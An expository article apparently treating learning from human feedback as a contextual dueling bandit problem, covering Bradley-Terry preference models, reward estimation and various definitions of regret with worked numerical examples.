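# Learning from human feedback as a contextual decision problem: value models of preference and regret guarantees

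## What does it mean to treat learning from human feedback as a decision problem?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods that improve a system using people's judgments of its outputs. A person scores an output, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply, or picks the better of two. Training then makes the kinds of output people judged better more likely. Developers of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) use these methods to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

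Collecting human judgments takes money and patience, so it matters which outputs the system shows people. It learns little if it shows only familiar answers, but most of the strange ones waste people's time and only occasionally is one better. Treating learning from feedback as a decision problem makes this choice explicit. The system is a learner that makes a series of decisions, gets a little feedback after each, and is penalized for bad ones along the way. Statisticians have studied such problems since the 1950s, and their methods let us ask precisely how much value the learner loses before it has worked out what people want.

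### One round of feedback

For language models, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, describe learning as a loop. Round t of the loop goes like this:

1. A prompt x_t arrives. It comes from a user or from a stock of questions, and in the basic version the learner has no say in it.
2. The learner picks a response y_t, or two responses y_t and y_t′.
3. A person judges. One response gets a rating, while two responses get a choice between them. The choice is partly a matter of chance: there is some probability P(y_t ≻ y_t′ | x_t) that the person prefers the first, and the learner sees only which response won this time.
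4. The learner adds the result to its record and updates its policy, which is the rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The next prompt arrives.

A language model is a policy because, given any prompt, it assigns a probability to every text that could follow. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon.

In step 3, the learner gets feedback only on the output it produced. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, it doesn't see the right answer after each attempt, nor does it learn what the person would have thought of any other output. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculate that a sentence of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible outputs, of which the learner gets to try one.

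### Bandits, contexts and duels

Problems with this kind of feedback are called bandit problems. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trace the name to a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The gambler pulls one arm per round and sees what that machine pays. The goal is to win nearly as much as the best machine would have paid, without knowing beforehand which machine that is.

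In a contextual bandit, the gambler gets some information before each pull, and the best arm depends on it. For a language model, that information is the prompt, since a recipe is a fine response to one prompt and a useless response to another. In a dueling bandit, the gambler pulls two arms at once and learns only which did better, not how much either one paid. A contextual dueling bandit combines the two, and it matches the round above, with two responses and a choice between them.

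All of these problems involve a conflict between exploration, which means finding out more, and exploitation, which means using what one already knows. Sokolov and colleagues illustrate it with online advertising. A website has to display a new advertisement to find out how often people click on it, but in the short run it earns more by displaying the one that already does well. A learner that only exploits can settle permanently on a mediocre response because a better one happened to get poor feedback early on, while one that only explores learns a great deal but serves its users badly throughout.

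How much this conflict matters depends on who does the judging. Liu and colleagues distinguish between collecting judgments from the users of a live product and paying annotators for them. With users, the quality of every response matters because somebody wanted a good answer. They point out that ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks for a preference, so both should be decent. Paid annotators don't need a good answer, so only the quality of the final model and the number of labels used to train it matter, and the learner can explore much more freely.

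### Which part of the usual pipeline is a bandit?

Most later work on RLHF follows the procedure that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce a supervised model. Second, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences by giving each response a single number. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the supervised model so that its responses scored well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original supervised model, which later sections call the reference policy, π_ref. Contractors preferred the outputs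 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the last step as a "bandit environment" in which the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. No person takes part in that loop, and the reward model can score as many responses as computing time allows, so a mistake there does almost no harm. For a theory of human feedback, the relevant bandit problem is a larger loop around the last two steps. In it, the learner chooses which responses to show people, people judge them, and the learner updates the reward model and policy from those judgments. The supervised step lies outside this loop and only supplies the starting policy.

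A language model writes a response piece by piece, but the response can be treated as either one action or a sequence of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes both views. In the finer view, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. This is a full reinforcement learning problem, though an unusually easy one. Each token fully determines the next state, which is the old text with that token added, and the reward comes only at the end. There is no outside world to explore along the way, so one may as well treat the finished text as a single choice.

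The other condition is that actions, here the model's responses, have no effect on the next state. A reinforcement learning problem that meets this condition reduces to a contextual bandit, as Cai (2025) states in *One Framework to Rule Them All*. The assumption is reasonable for separate questions from separate people, because an answer about tax law does not change what the next person asks. It fails in a conversation, where the user's second message is a reaction to the model's first. Tasks with several steps need more complex methods.

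Even when the simplification holds, a single number for a whole response doesn't identify which sentence was bad. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in robotics and games, learners usually treat the reward of a sequence as the sum of the rewards for its steps, which helps them assign credit to each step. The bandit view loses this advantage. They describe a partial remedy for language models, which divides the total reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, the internal numbers that record how heavily it draws on each token.

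### Fixed logs, batches and live collection

In this loop, the learner updates after every judgment. Learners in practice often work differently, and the differences determine what they can learn.

In offline learning, the learner trains on a fixed log of comparisons. In periodic collection, which most papers call iterative, developers gather a batch of comparisons, train, and use the improved policy to write the responses for the next batch. In fully online collection, developers update the policy continually, and each new comparison uses responses from its latest version. Ouyang and colleagues said that their second and third steps could repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons used responses from the supervised models, which puts their work closer to offline learning. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's early Claude models and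 Meta's Llama 2 as evidence that periodic collection improves results considerably, but Liu and colleagues observe that such projects have typically run only a few iterations with large batches.

A small invented example shows what a fixed log can miss. A six-year-old asks why the sky is blue, and the supervised model has three responses in its repertoire:

| Response | Chance that the supervised model writes it | What people would think |
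|---|---|---|
| A: a textbook paragraph on the scattering of light | 70% | worst |
| B: two plain sentences | 29.9% | better |
| C: a comparison with something the child knows | 0.1% | best |

Suppose annotators rank nine responses to this prompt, the largest number in OpenAI's procedure. The chance that C is among them is below 1%. Even a log of 200 separate comparisons on this one prompt would omit C about two times in three. From such a log, the learner can establish that B beats A but not whether C is excellent or terrible, and ten times as many judgments of A against B would not change that. The learner can still guess at C from similar responses to other prompts, and the guess may be good if everyday analogies did well there, but nobody has checked it on this prompt.

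The log in the example lacks what theorists call coverage. A policy trained offline has a guarantee only if the log contains enough of what the best policy would do. Liu and colleagues describe periodic collection as a way to approximate this by collecting data from better policies over time. This can fail. In the example, the second batch comes from a policy that has learned to favor B, and C may be as rare as before. Online collection can fail in the same way if the learner only draws responses from its current policy, which Liu and colleagues call passive exploration. An active learner would show C to somebody because nobody has judged it yet, and would probably need only a few rounds to learn how good it is.

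*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that data from adaptive exploration improves coverage but can destabilize training unless the exploration is controlled.

### From search engines to language models

The idea of learning from duels grew out of web search. Search engine operators want to know how useful their results are, but no user can say that a page of results is worth 5.6. Clicks are a poor substitute, because people tend to click results near the top. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, built on a technique that avoids this problem by mixing the results of two ranking methods into one list, so that clicks show which method the user prefers. They objected to learning from old usage logs because the learner has no control over what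 users saw, which biases its training data, much as in the example above. They also assumed that every ranking method has a hidden value, and that the chance of winning a duel rises with the difference in value. Most of the theory of human feedback still relies on an assumption of this form.

In parallel work, Yue, Broder and colleagues treated the case of a short list of candidates in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, which had a journal version in 2012. Their example is a search system installed for a new customer, which must find which of its K built-in ranking methods suits the customer's documents without serving bad results for long. Their solution explores first, dropping candidates that lose too often until one is left, and then uses that one for all remaining rounds. According to *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation* (2016), telling rankers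 apart takes ten to a hundred times fewer observations with duels, or relative comparisons, than with a separate payoff for each ranker. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) considered six candidates, or arms, realistic for search engines.

In machine translation, the learner chooses from an enormous set of possible outputs. Sokolov and colleagues called this problem bandit structured prediction, meaning that the learner's single action is a complex object such as a whole sentence. They simulated a user who scores one translation at a time and had a system trained on European Parliament proceedings adapt to news commentary. On a standard scale of overlap with human translations, the system began at 0.258, while a system trained on news in the ordinary way reached 0.285. Feedback on single translations raised the first system's score to 0.271, and a dueling method raised it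 to 0.273, so both kinds of limited feedback closed about half the gap. The dueling method did slightly better but used twice as much feedback per round, which Sokolov and colleagues doubted real users would always supply.

Their simulated user was perfectly consistent, however, which removes the main reason to prefer duels. Real raters are erratic. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues examined, a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from a particular person. When they added this kind of noise to their simulation, the learner still improved about as much as without it. By then, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) had also applied the approach to neural networks.

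Moving from translation to language models required few changes. OpenAI's team listed translation among its influences, and Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between improving a translation system with user feedback and refining a language model with RLHF. But the prompts broadened from sentences to translate to nearly anything a person might type, and people's judgments changed from scores to comparisons.

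### What a guarantee needs

To prove anything about how well a learner will do, we have to specify three things that the round protocol leaves open.

The theorem needs a model of how people judge responses. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model has to allow for chance. It also has to connect the comparisons to each other, or else a thousand comparisons between A and B would provide no information about a third response. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r*(x, y) and the difference between two rewards determines the odds that one response is preferred to the other. The theorem also needs a rule for picking responses, because the data cover only the responses the learner chose to show. A proof must establish that the rule keeps gathering information wherever the learner would otherwise repeat the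 same mistake. Finally, the theorem needs a measure of loss. This is regret, the total value lost over T rounds compared with some ideal policy, and it can look quite different for a company with live users and one with paid annotators.

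## How do human choices reveal a hidden value?

The learner can't observe the reward r*(x, y) of a response directly, so it has to infer it from people's choices. In a value-based preference model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the two responses' rewards. With enough choices, the learner can then estimate the rewards from how often people prefer each response to the alternatives.

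### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual value-based model is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on playing strength, which Bradley and Terry developed further in 1952. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, the formula is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = e^r*(x, y) / (e^r*(x, y) + e^r*(x, y′)) = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)),

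where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) is the logistic function. It turns any difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives one half, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A gives steps that work, B gives the same steps with a lot of padding, and C only suggests a dry cleaner. Let their rewards be 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and B beats C with the same probability. A beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.881, so C is still chosen over A about one time in eight.

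Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed value, but each annotator's perception of that value includes a personal bias, which can differ between responses. The annotator always picks the response that looks better, so the only randomness is in which annotator is asked. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, we get the Bradley-Terry formula. We can also get it by assuming that a single person's opinion varies from one occasion to the next.

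These assumptions leave the learner with far fewer numbers to estimate. Nine responses to one prompt form 36 pairs, but eight reward differences determine all 36 probabilities. The learner can therefore predict how A would compare with C after seeing each compared only with B.

An example in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) shows how well this can work. Researchers presented 303 students in Vienna with all fifteen pairs of six foreign universities and asked which university in each pair they would rather visit. Cattelan fitted a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model with Stockholm's value set to 0, and estimated Paris at 0.561 and London at 0.982. The five fitted values reproduce all fifteen results to within four percentage points, counting "no preference" as half a vote for each side. However, choosing among six universities is much simpler than choosing among texts.

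### Other link functions

The logistic function is one example of a link function, the function F in the general value-based model

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = F(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)).

Kaufmann and colleagues give two minimal conditions for F. It must increase, so that a better response wins more often, and it must satisfy F(u) = 1 − F(−u), so that the chances of the two results add up to one. Many functions meet both conditions. Thurstone's 1927 model, which Cattelan used for the universities, uses the cumulative normal distribution as its link, and theorists also study a straight line that levels off at 0 and 1.

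Suppose the learner knows that A beats B 73.1% of the time and that B beats C 73.1% of the time. Its prediction for A against C depends on the link:

| Link function | Reward difference behind a 73.1% win rate | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 1.00 | 88.1% |
| Cumulative normal (Thurstone) | 0.62 | 89.1% |
| Straight line, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.46 | 96.2% |

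The rewards in the middle column are in different units, so only the predictions are comparable. Distinguishing the logistic link from the normal one on this evidence would take thousands of comparisons. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic link to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

Whether the learner needs the right link depends on its goal. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since the aim is to find the best one, so they propose training an ordinary classifier instead. But Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that an unknown link can make it impossible to determine the best policy, even with only two candidate links.

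These positions are compatible, because knowing the order of the answers is enough only when the learner can choose separately for each prompt. A change in training might raise answers from B-quality to A-quality on half of all prompts and lower them from B-quality to C-quality on the other half. If A, B and C earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the average reward stays at 1. If they earn 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is the same, but the average falls from 1.9 to 1. Regret is the total reward lost, so a theory of regret needs the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order.

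Wang and colleagues also show that the best policy can be impossible to determine if people always choose the better response. The learner uses how often people choose the worse response to estimate how much better the other one is. If they never choose the worse one, the learner can't distinguish a small difference from a large one.

Every link of this kind also implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then the probability that A beats C is at least the larger of those two probabilities. None of these models can therefore represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A later section covers such preferences.

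### Choosing among several responses, and rating one

A person may see K responses and pick a favorite. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses the standard extension, the multinomial logit model:

P(y_k | x) = e^r*(x, y_k) / (e^r*(x, y_1) + … + e^r*(x, y_K)).

With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If people see all three answers about the wine stain, they pick A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. A full ranking works like a series of picks in which the person chooses a favorite, then a favorite among the rest, and so on. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is therefore 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49%.

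In this model, adding another response never changes the odds between two responses that were already there. Fang and colleagues note that critics find this too restrictive. For example, if we add a response that differs from A by one comma and also has reward 2, B's share falls from 24.5% to 14.7% under the formula. People would probably treat the two copies as one option, so B would keep its share. This matters in practice because language models often produce near-copies when they answer the same prompt several times.

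Direct feedback, such as a thumbs-up, needs no second response. The simplest model makes the probability of a thumbs-up σ(r*(x, y)), so a response with reward 0 gets a thumbs-up half the time. Thumbs are plentiful in live products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on a toy dataset, in which reward models were trained on thumbs from separate conversations and then tested on ranking responses to the same prompt. Models trained on paired preferences ranked them better, although the gap became marginal above 100,000 samples.

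### What comparisons cannot reveal

If we subtract 3 from all three rewards in the example, they become −1, −2 and −3. The differences are unchanged, so A still beats B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.881, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could, because under the simple model above, A would get a thumbs-up 88% of the time with the original rewards but only 27% of the time with the new ones.

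Adding a constant c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes none of the choice probabilities, and the constant can be different for every prompt. Comparisons therefore identify the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant. Statisticians fix the constant by convention, such as making the rewards sum to zero or setting one item's reward to zero, as Cattelan did with Stockholm.

Even with the constant missing, the learner can find the best response to a prompt and calculate how much worse another response is, but it can't determine whether the best response is any good. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A system that learns only from comparisons therefore can't determine when to decline to answer or which prompts it handles worst. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) develops one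 remedy, which is to let people reject everything on offer. The "none of these" option then serves as the zero point, and a positive reward means that a response is acceptable.

The scale of the rewards is also a convention. Raters who pay half as much attention when judging responses with rewards 4, 2 and 0 make the same choices as fully attentive raters judging responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choices reveal only the product of attention and reward difference. A unit of reward is therefore defined relative to the noise in people's judgments, as the difference at which they choose the better response 73.1% of the time.

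### Estimating the rewards

To estimate rewards from a record of n comparisons, write y_s⁺ for the response that won comparison s and y_s⁻ for the one that lost. Take any candidate reward function r. If r were the true one and people answered independently, the probability of the whole record would be the product of the probabilities of its results,

σ(r(x_1, y_1⁺) − r(x_1, y_1⁻)) × … × σ(r(x_n, y_n⁺) − r(x_n, y_n⁻)).

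Maximum-likelihood estimation chooses the candidate that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best candidate where it was. Flipping the sign then gives a loss to minimize:

L(r) = −Σ_s log σ(r(x_s, y_s⁺) − r(x_s, y_s⁻)).

A candidate that rates the two responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on a comparison, whichever response wins. The loss is 0.13 if the candidate rates the winner 2 higher and 2.13 if it rates the loser 2 higher, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For a choice among K responses, the loss is the negative logarithm of the multinomial logit probability of the winning response.

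With just two responses one can do the estimate by hand. Say A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and let d be the unknown difference between their rewards. The loss is

L(d) = −73 log σ(d) − 27 log(1 − σ(d)),

and its derivative is 100σ(d) − 73. Setting this to zero gives σ(d) = 0.73, so the estimate is d = log(73/27) = 0.995, very close to the true value of 1.

Another hundred people might have chosen A 68 times or 78 times, so the estimate should come with a margin of error. Stanford's *The Bradley-Terry model* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the standard method, which uses the curvature of the loss at its lowest point. If the loss curves sharply there, even slightly different values of d fit much worse. Here the curvature is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7, and the standard error is one divided by its square root, or 0.225. A 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. Even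 after a hundred judgments of one pair, then, the share of people who prefer A could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%. Halving the standard error would take four hundred judgments.

### How much one comparison is worth

The learner estimates a reward difference from a measured win rate, and the slope of the link function determines how accurate that estimate can be. Where the link is steep, a small change in the reward difference produces a large change in how often a response wins. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 lifts the win rate by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 10 to 11 lifts the win rate by only 0.003 points, which is too small to detect in a few hundred comparisons.

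Lopsided win rates fluctuate less, which makes up for part of the loss. For a general link F, one comparison carries information F′(d)² / (F(d)(1 − F(d))) about the difference d. In the Bradley-Terry model, F is the logistic function σ, whose slope is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so this information equals the slope. The third column below shows how many comparisons it takes to match the standard error of 0.225 from the hand calculation.

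| Reward difference | Slope of the logistic function | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.225 | One divided by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 79 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 188 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 434,000 | about 22,000 |

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) likens a comparison between two options of very different value to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little insight into the ability of either player. The game does show who is better. Similarly, when two values differ by 10, a single comparison almost settles their order, but estimating the size of the gap takes hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

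If A wins all 100 comparisons, every increase in d makes that record more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of d is infinite. The true difference might still be ordinary, since a difference of 5 produces 100 straight wins about half the time. Statisticians handle this by penalizing large rewards or starting from a prior belief about them. Theorists usually assume a known limit, R_max, on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

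That limit also puts a floor under the slope. The inverse slope κ is one divided by the smallest slope within the range:

κ = 1 / min σ′(u), over all u between −R_max and R_max.

For the logistic link, κ equals e^R_max + 2 + e^−R_max, so it grows exponentially with the reward range. In the wine-stain example, R_max is 2 and κ is about 9.5. The value of κ depends on the most lopsided pair that could occur, even if the learner mostly sees closely matched ones. Many regret bounds contain κ as a factor, and a later section covers whether learning really takes longer by that factor. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses κ for the smallest slope itself, so a small κ there corresponds to a large κ here.

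### Rewards for responses that nobody has judged

The hand calculation used 100 judgments of one pair, but in real reward-modeling datasets each response typically appears in a single comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this use of the Bradley-Terry model with its use in a chatbot arena, where people compare the answers of competing language models. In the arena, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to give each model its own score. In reward modeling, N responses give only N/2 comparisons, and estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Even with enough comparisons, the scores would be useless for a response the learner has never seen.

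The learner therefore has to estimate a function that gives similar rewards to similar responses:

- A linear reward model describes each prompt and response by a list of known features φ(x, y) and computes the reward as a weighted sum, θ·φ(x, y), so that only the weights θ are unknown.
- A kernel model estimates the reward of a response from the judgments of other responses, which count for more the more similar they are according to a fixed measure called the kernel.
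- A neural reward model is a network that computes the reward and adjusts its own internal features during training, as the reward models for chatbots do.

With any of these, a judgment about wine stains can improve the estimate for a response about coffee stains. This also changes which comparisons are worth making. For a linear model, *Reviving The Classics* shows that a good comparison needs both an uncertain result and two responses with very different features. People will split evenly between two nearly identical responses, but the learner gains almost nothing from the result because the responses' features barely differ.

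### What the learner has to assume

The guarantees in the following sections rely on realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the true reward function, at least up to the constant for each prompt. If a linear model's only feature is length but people care about accuracy, no weight gives the right rewards, and more data will only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ones. Neural networks can represent far more functions, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. Realizability also presupposes that a true reward function exists. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out that real comparisons may violate the Bradley-Terry model, and they work out precise conditions under which it is appropriate.

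The reward also can't change over time or depend on which other response is shown. Raters may disagree, but only through the random variation around a common value that the link function allows. Raters who systematically favor longer answers, for example, break this assumption, and the learned reward will include their bias.

Finally, the calculation of the standard error treated the 100 answers as independent. Cattelan warns that several answers from the same judge may not be. Sun and colleagues spell out assumptions under which an annotator who sees the same pair again always gives the same answer. Under those assumptions, if ten people judged A against B ten times each, the learner would have ten independent answers instead of a hundred. The standard error would be about 0.7, too large to say with any confidence that A is better.

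An active learner chooses each new pair of responses based on earlier answers, so its comparisons are not independent. Regret proofs rely on the weaker assumption that, once the learner has chosen a pair, the person's answer depends on the rewards of those two responses and not on anything that happened before.

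## What is regret, and which kind should a learner be judged by?

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with some ideal policy. Theorists disagree about what the ideal policy is, which responses count, and whether losses during learning matter, so the same learner can have low regret under one definition and high regret under another.

### Adding up the losses

In the simplest version, the ideal policy gives every prompt x its best response, y*(x). If the learner shows one response per round, its cumulative regret after T rounds is

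Regret(T) = Σ_t [r*(x_t, y*(x_t)) − r*(x_t, y_t)].

Suppose the question about the wine stain comes up four times and the learner answers C, B, A and A. The rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, so its total regret is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. Because regret depends only on differences in reward, a learner with zero regret may still give bad answers if the best available answer is bad.

Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try responses before it can know which is best. The important question is how fast regret grows. A learner that always answers B loses 1 per round forever, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than that, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero:

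| Regret after T rounds | Average loss, T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10√T | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 log T | 0.46 | 0.009 | 0.00014 |

A learner with such sub-linear regret may never stop making mistakes, but they become rare enough that its average regret per round approaches zero. For example, a learner that gives answer C in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and A otherwise, has regret of about 2√T. Verma and colleagues' claim that such a learner will eventually find the best response and recommend nothing else is therefore slightly too strong.

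Since people's choices are partly random, regret is random too. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of regret bound. One limits expected regret, so a learner that usually does well can satisfy it despite occasionally failing badly. The other limits regret with probability at least 1 − δ for a small δ, such as 0.05, but does not limit it in the remaining cases.

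### The loss of the final policy

Simple regret, the expected loss of the policy that the learner delivers at the end, is the right measure when only that final policy matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with tests of a face cream. Every patient in the trial needs a good treatment, so each poor choice counts. The maker of the cream tests several formulas before selling one, and only the quality of the one sold matters.

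A bound on cumulative regret also gives a bound on simple regret. After T rounds, the learner has used T policies, π_1 to π_T. If all prompts come from the same distribution and the learner picks one of these policies uniformly at random for a new prompt, its expected loss is the average of the T policies' losses, which is the expected cumulative regret divided by T. Averaging the probabilities that the T policies give to each response produces a single policy with the same expected loss. Theorists call this online-to-batch conversion.

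A bound on cumulative regret also gives the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error. If cumulative regret after T comparisons is at most C√T, the averaged policy loses at most C/√T, so C²/ε² comparisons are enough to reach an error of ε. With C = 10, that is 10,000 comparisons for an error of 0.1 and 40,000 for an error of 0.05. If cumulative regret is at most 10 log T, about 650 and 1,460 comparisons are enough for the same two errors.

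The averaged policy is an odd thing to deliver because it includes the learner's earliest and worst attempts. The latest policy is usually better, but a bound on total regret doesn't guarantee that, since the learner might have tried something risky in the last round.

A learner that keeps cumulative regret very low gives up some accuracy in its final choice. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for a fixed set of options with numerical payoffs. The best algorithms for cumulative regret try each worse option only about log T times in T rounds, so the probability that bad luck hides the best option falls only as a power of T. A learner that tries every option equally often has far more evidence about each, and its simple regret falls exponentially. This advantage can take many rounds to appear. In their simulations with small or moderate numbers of rounds, some strategies designed for low cumulative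 regret chose better final options than equal sampling did.

With prompts, a designer can adjust the trade-off. In *Proportional Response*, Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm with a setting ω between 1 and the number of possible actions. In favorable problems, where the best action beats the next by a clear margin for every context, raising ω to 16 can make the guarantee on simple regret about four times better than the best worst-case rate, but the guarantee on cumulative regret becomes about four times worse. They also prove that no algorithm can improve simple regret in this way without making cumulative regret worse.

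### Two responses, several ways to count

When the learner shows two responses, each has its own loss, ℓ_t and ℓ_t′, compared with the best response to the prompt. Average regret adds up (ℓ_t + ℓ_t′)/2. Weak regret counts only the better response, so it adds up the smaller loss, and strong regret adds up the larger one. For the wine stain, one round costs:

| Pair shown | Average regret | Weak regret | Strong regret |
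|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

Papers define these terms differently. The definition of strong regret here follows Busa-Fekete and colleagues. Yue and colleagues, who proposed both strong and weak regret, defined strong regret as the sum of the two losses, and *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) uses the mean of the two. The choice hardly affects growth rates, because the larger loss is between one and two times the average.

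Weak regret can grow much more slowly than the other kinds. To avoid all strong regret, the learner must show A next to A, which provides no information. To avoid weak regret, it only has to include A, so it can keep testing A against other responses without adding regret. Chen and Frazier (2017) used this idea in an algorithm in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*. The winner of each series of duels stays and meets the next challenger, and an option with a long winning record has to lose its whole lead before another replaces it. The chance that the best option is replaced therefore shrinks geometrically as its lead grows, and total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues. Strong regret must grow at least as fast as log T in the worst case.

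The fair measure depends on how people use the two options. Chen and Frazier give the example of a food delivery app, where a customer is happy as long as the favorite restaurant is on the list. When a search engine mixes two rankings into one page, by contrast, results from the worse ranking take up space. A chatbot that offers two answers falls in between. Weak regret assumes that the user ends up with the better answer, but in the Bradley-Terry model a user who sees A and C still picks C 12% of the time. If those picks are mistakes, the answer the user keeps has an expected loss of 0.24. The user also has to read both answers.

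Some guarantees for language models count regret for only one of the two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) counts only the first, on the grounds that users will take the response they like best. In the algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the second response always comes from the reference policy, and the regret bound leaves it out. If that policy always answered C, a learner that had learned the best answer to the wine-stain question would show A and C in every round. It would have no regret by this count, but its average regret would grow by 1 per round.

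When the two responses must differ, even a system with perfect knowledge has some strong regret. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies a system that must show each user answers from two distinct personas. The best it can do is show the top two, so its regret in every round is at least the gap between them. The paper subtracts this minimum and reports only the excess. For the wine stain, the minimum is 1 per round, from showing A and B.

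### Regret in votes

Yue and colleagues measured losses in preference probabilities rather than in reward. If y is the learner's response and y* the best one, the preference-based loss is

P(y* ≻ y | x) − 1/2.

This regret is 0 when y is as good as the best response, and it can't exceed one half. Adding one half to it gives the share of people who would prefer the best response to y. That share is easier to interpret than a unit of reward, and it doesn't require rewards to exist, only a response that beats the others. If no such response exists, theorists can compare the learner with an equilibrium policy, as *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) does.

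In the Bradley-Terry model, B has a preference-based loss of 0.231 and C has one of 0.381. C falls twice as far short of the best response in reward as B does, but its preference-based loss is only 1.65 times as large. Among much worse responses, the loss barely changes. It is 0.493 for a response 5 units below the best and 0.49995 for one 10 units below.

A bound on one kind of loss still gives a bound on the other. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the loss in votes is at most a quarter of the loss in reward. In the other direction, the curve bends downward for positive differences, which gives

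loss in reward ≤ [R_max / (σ(R_max) − 1/2)] × loss in votes.

The factor is 5.25 for a reward range of 2 and about 20 for a range of 10.

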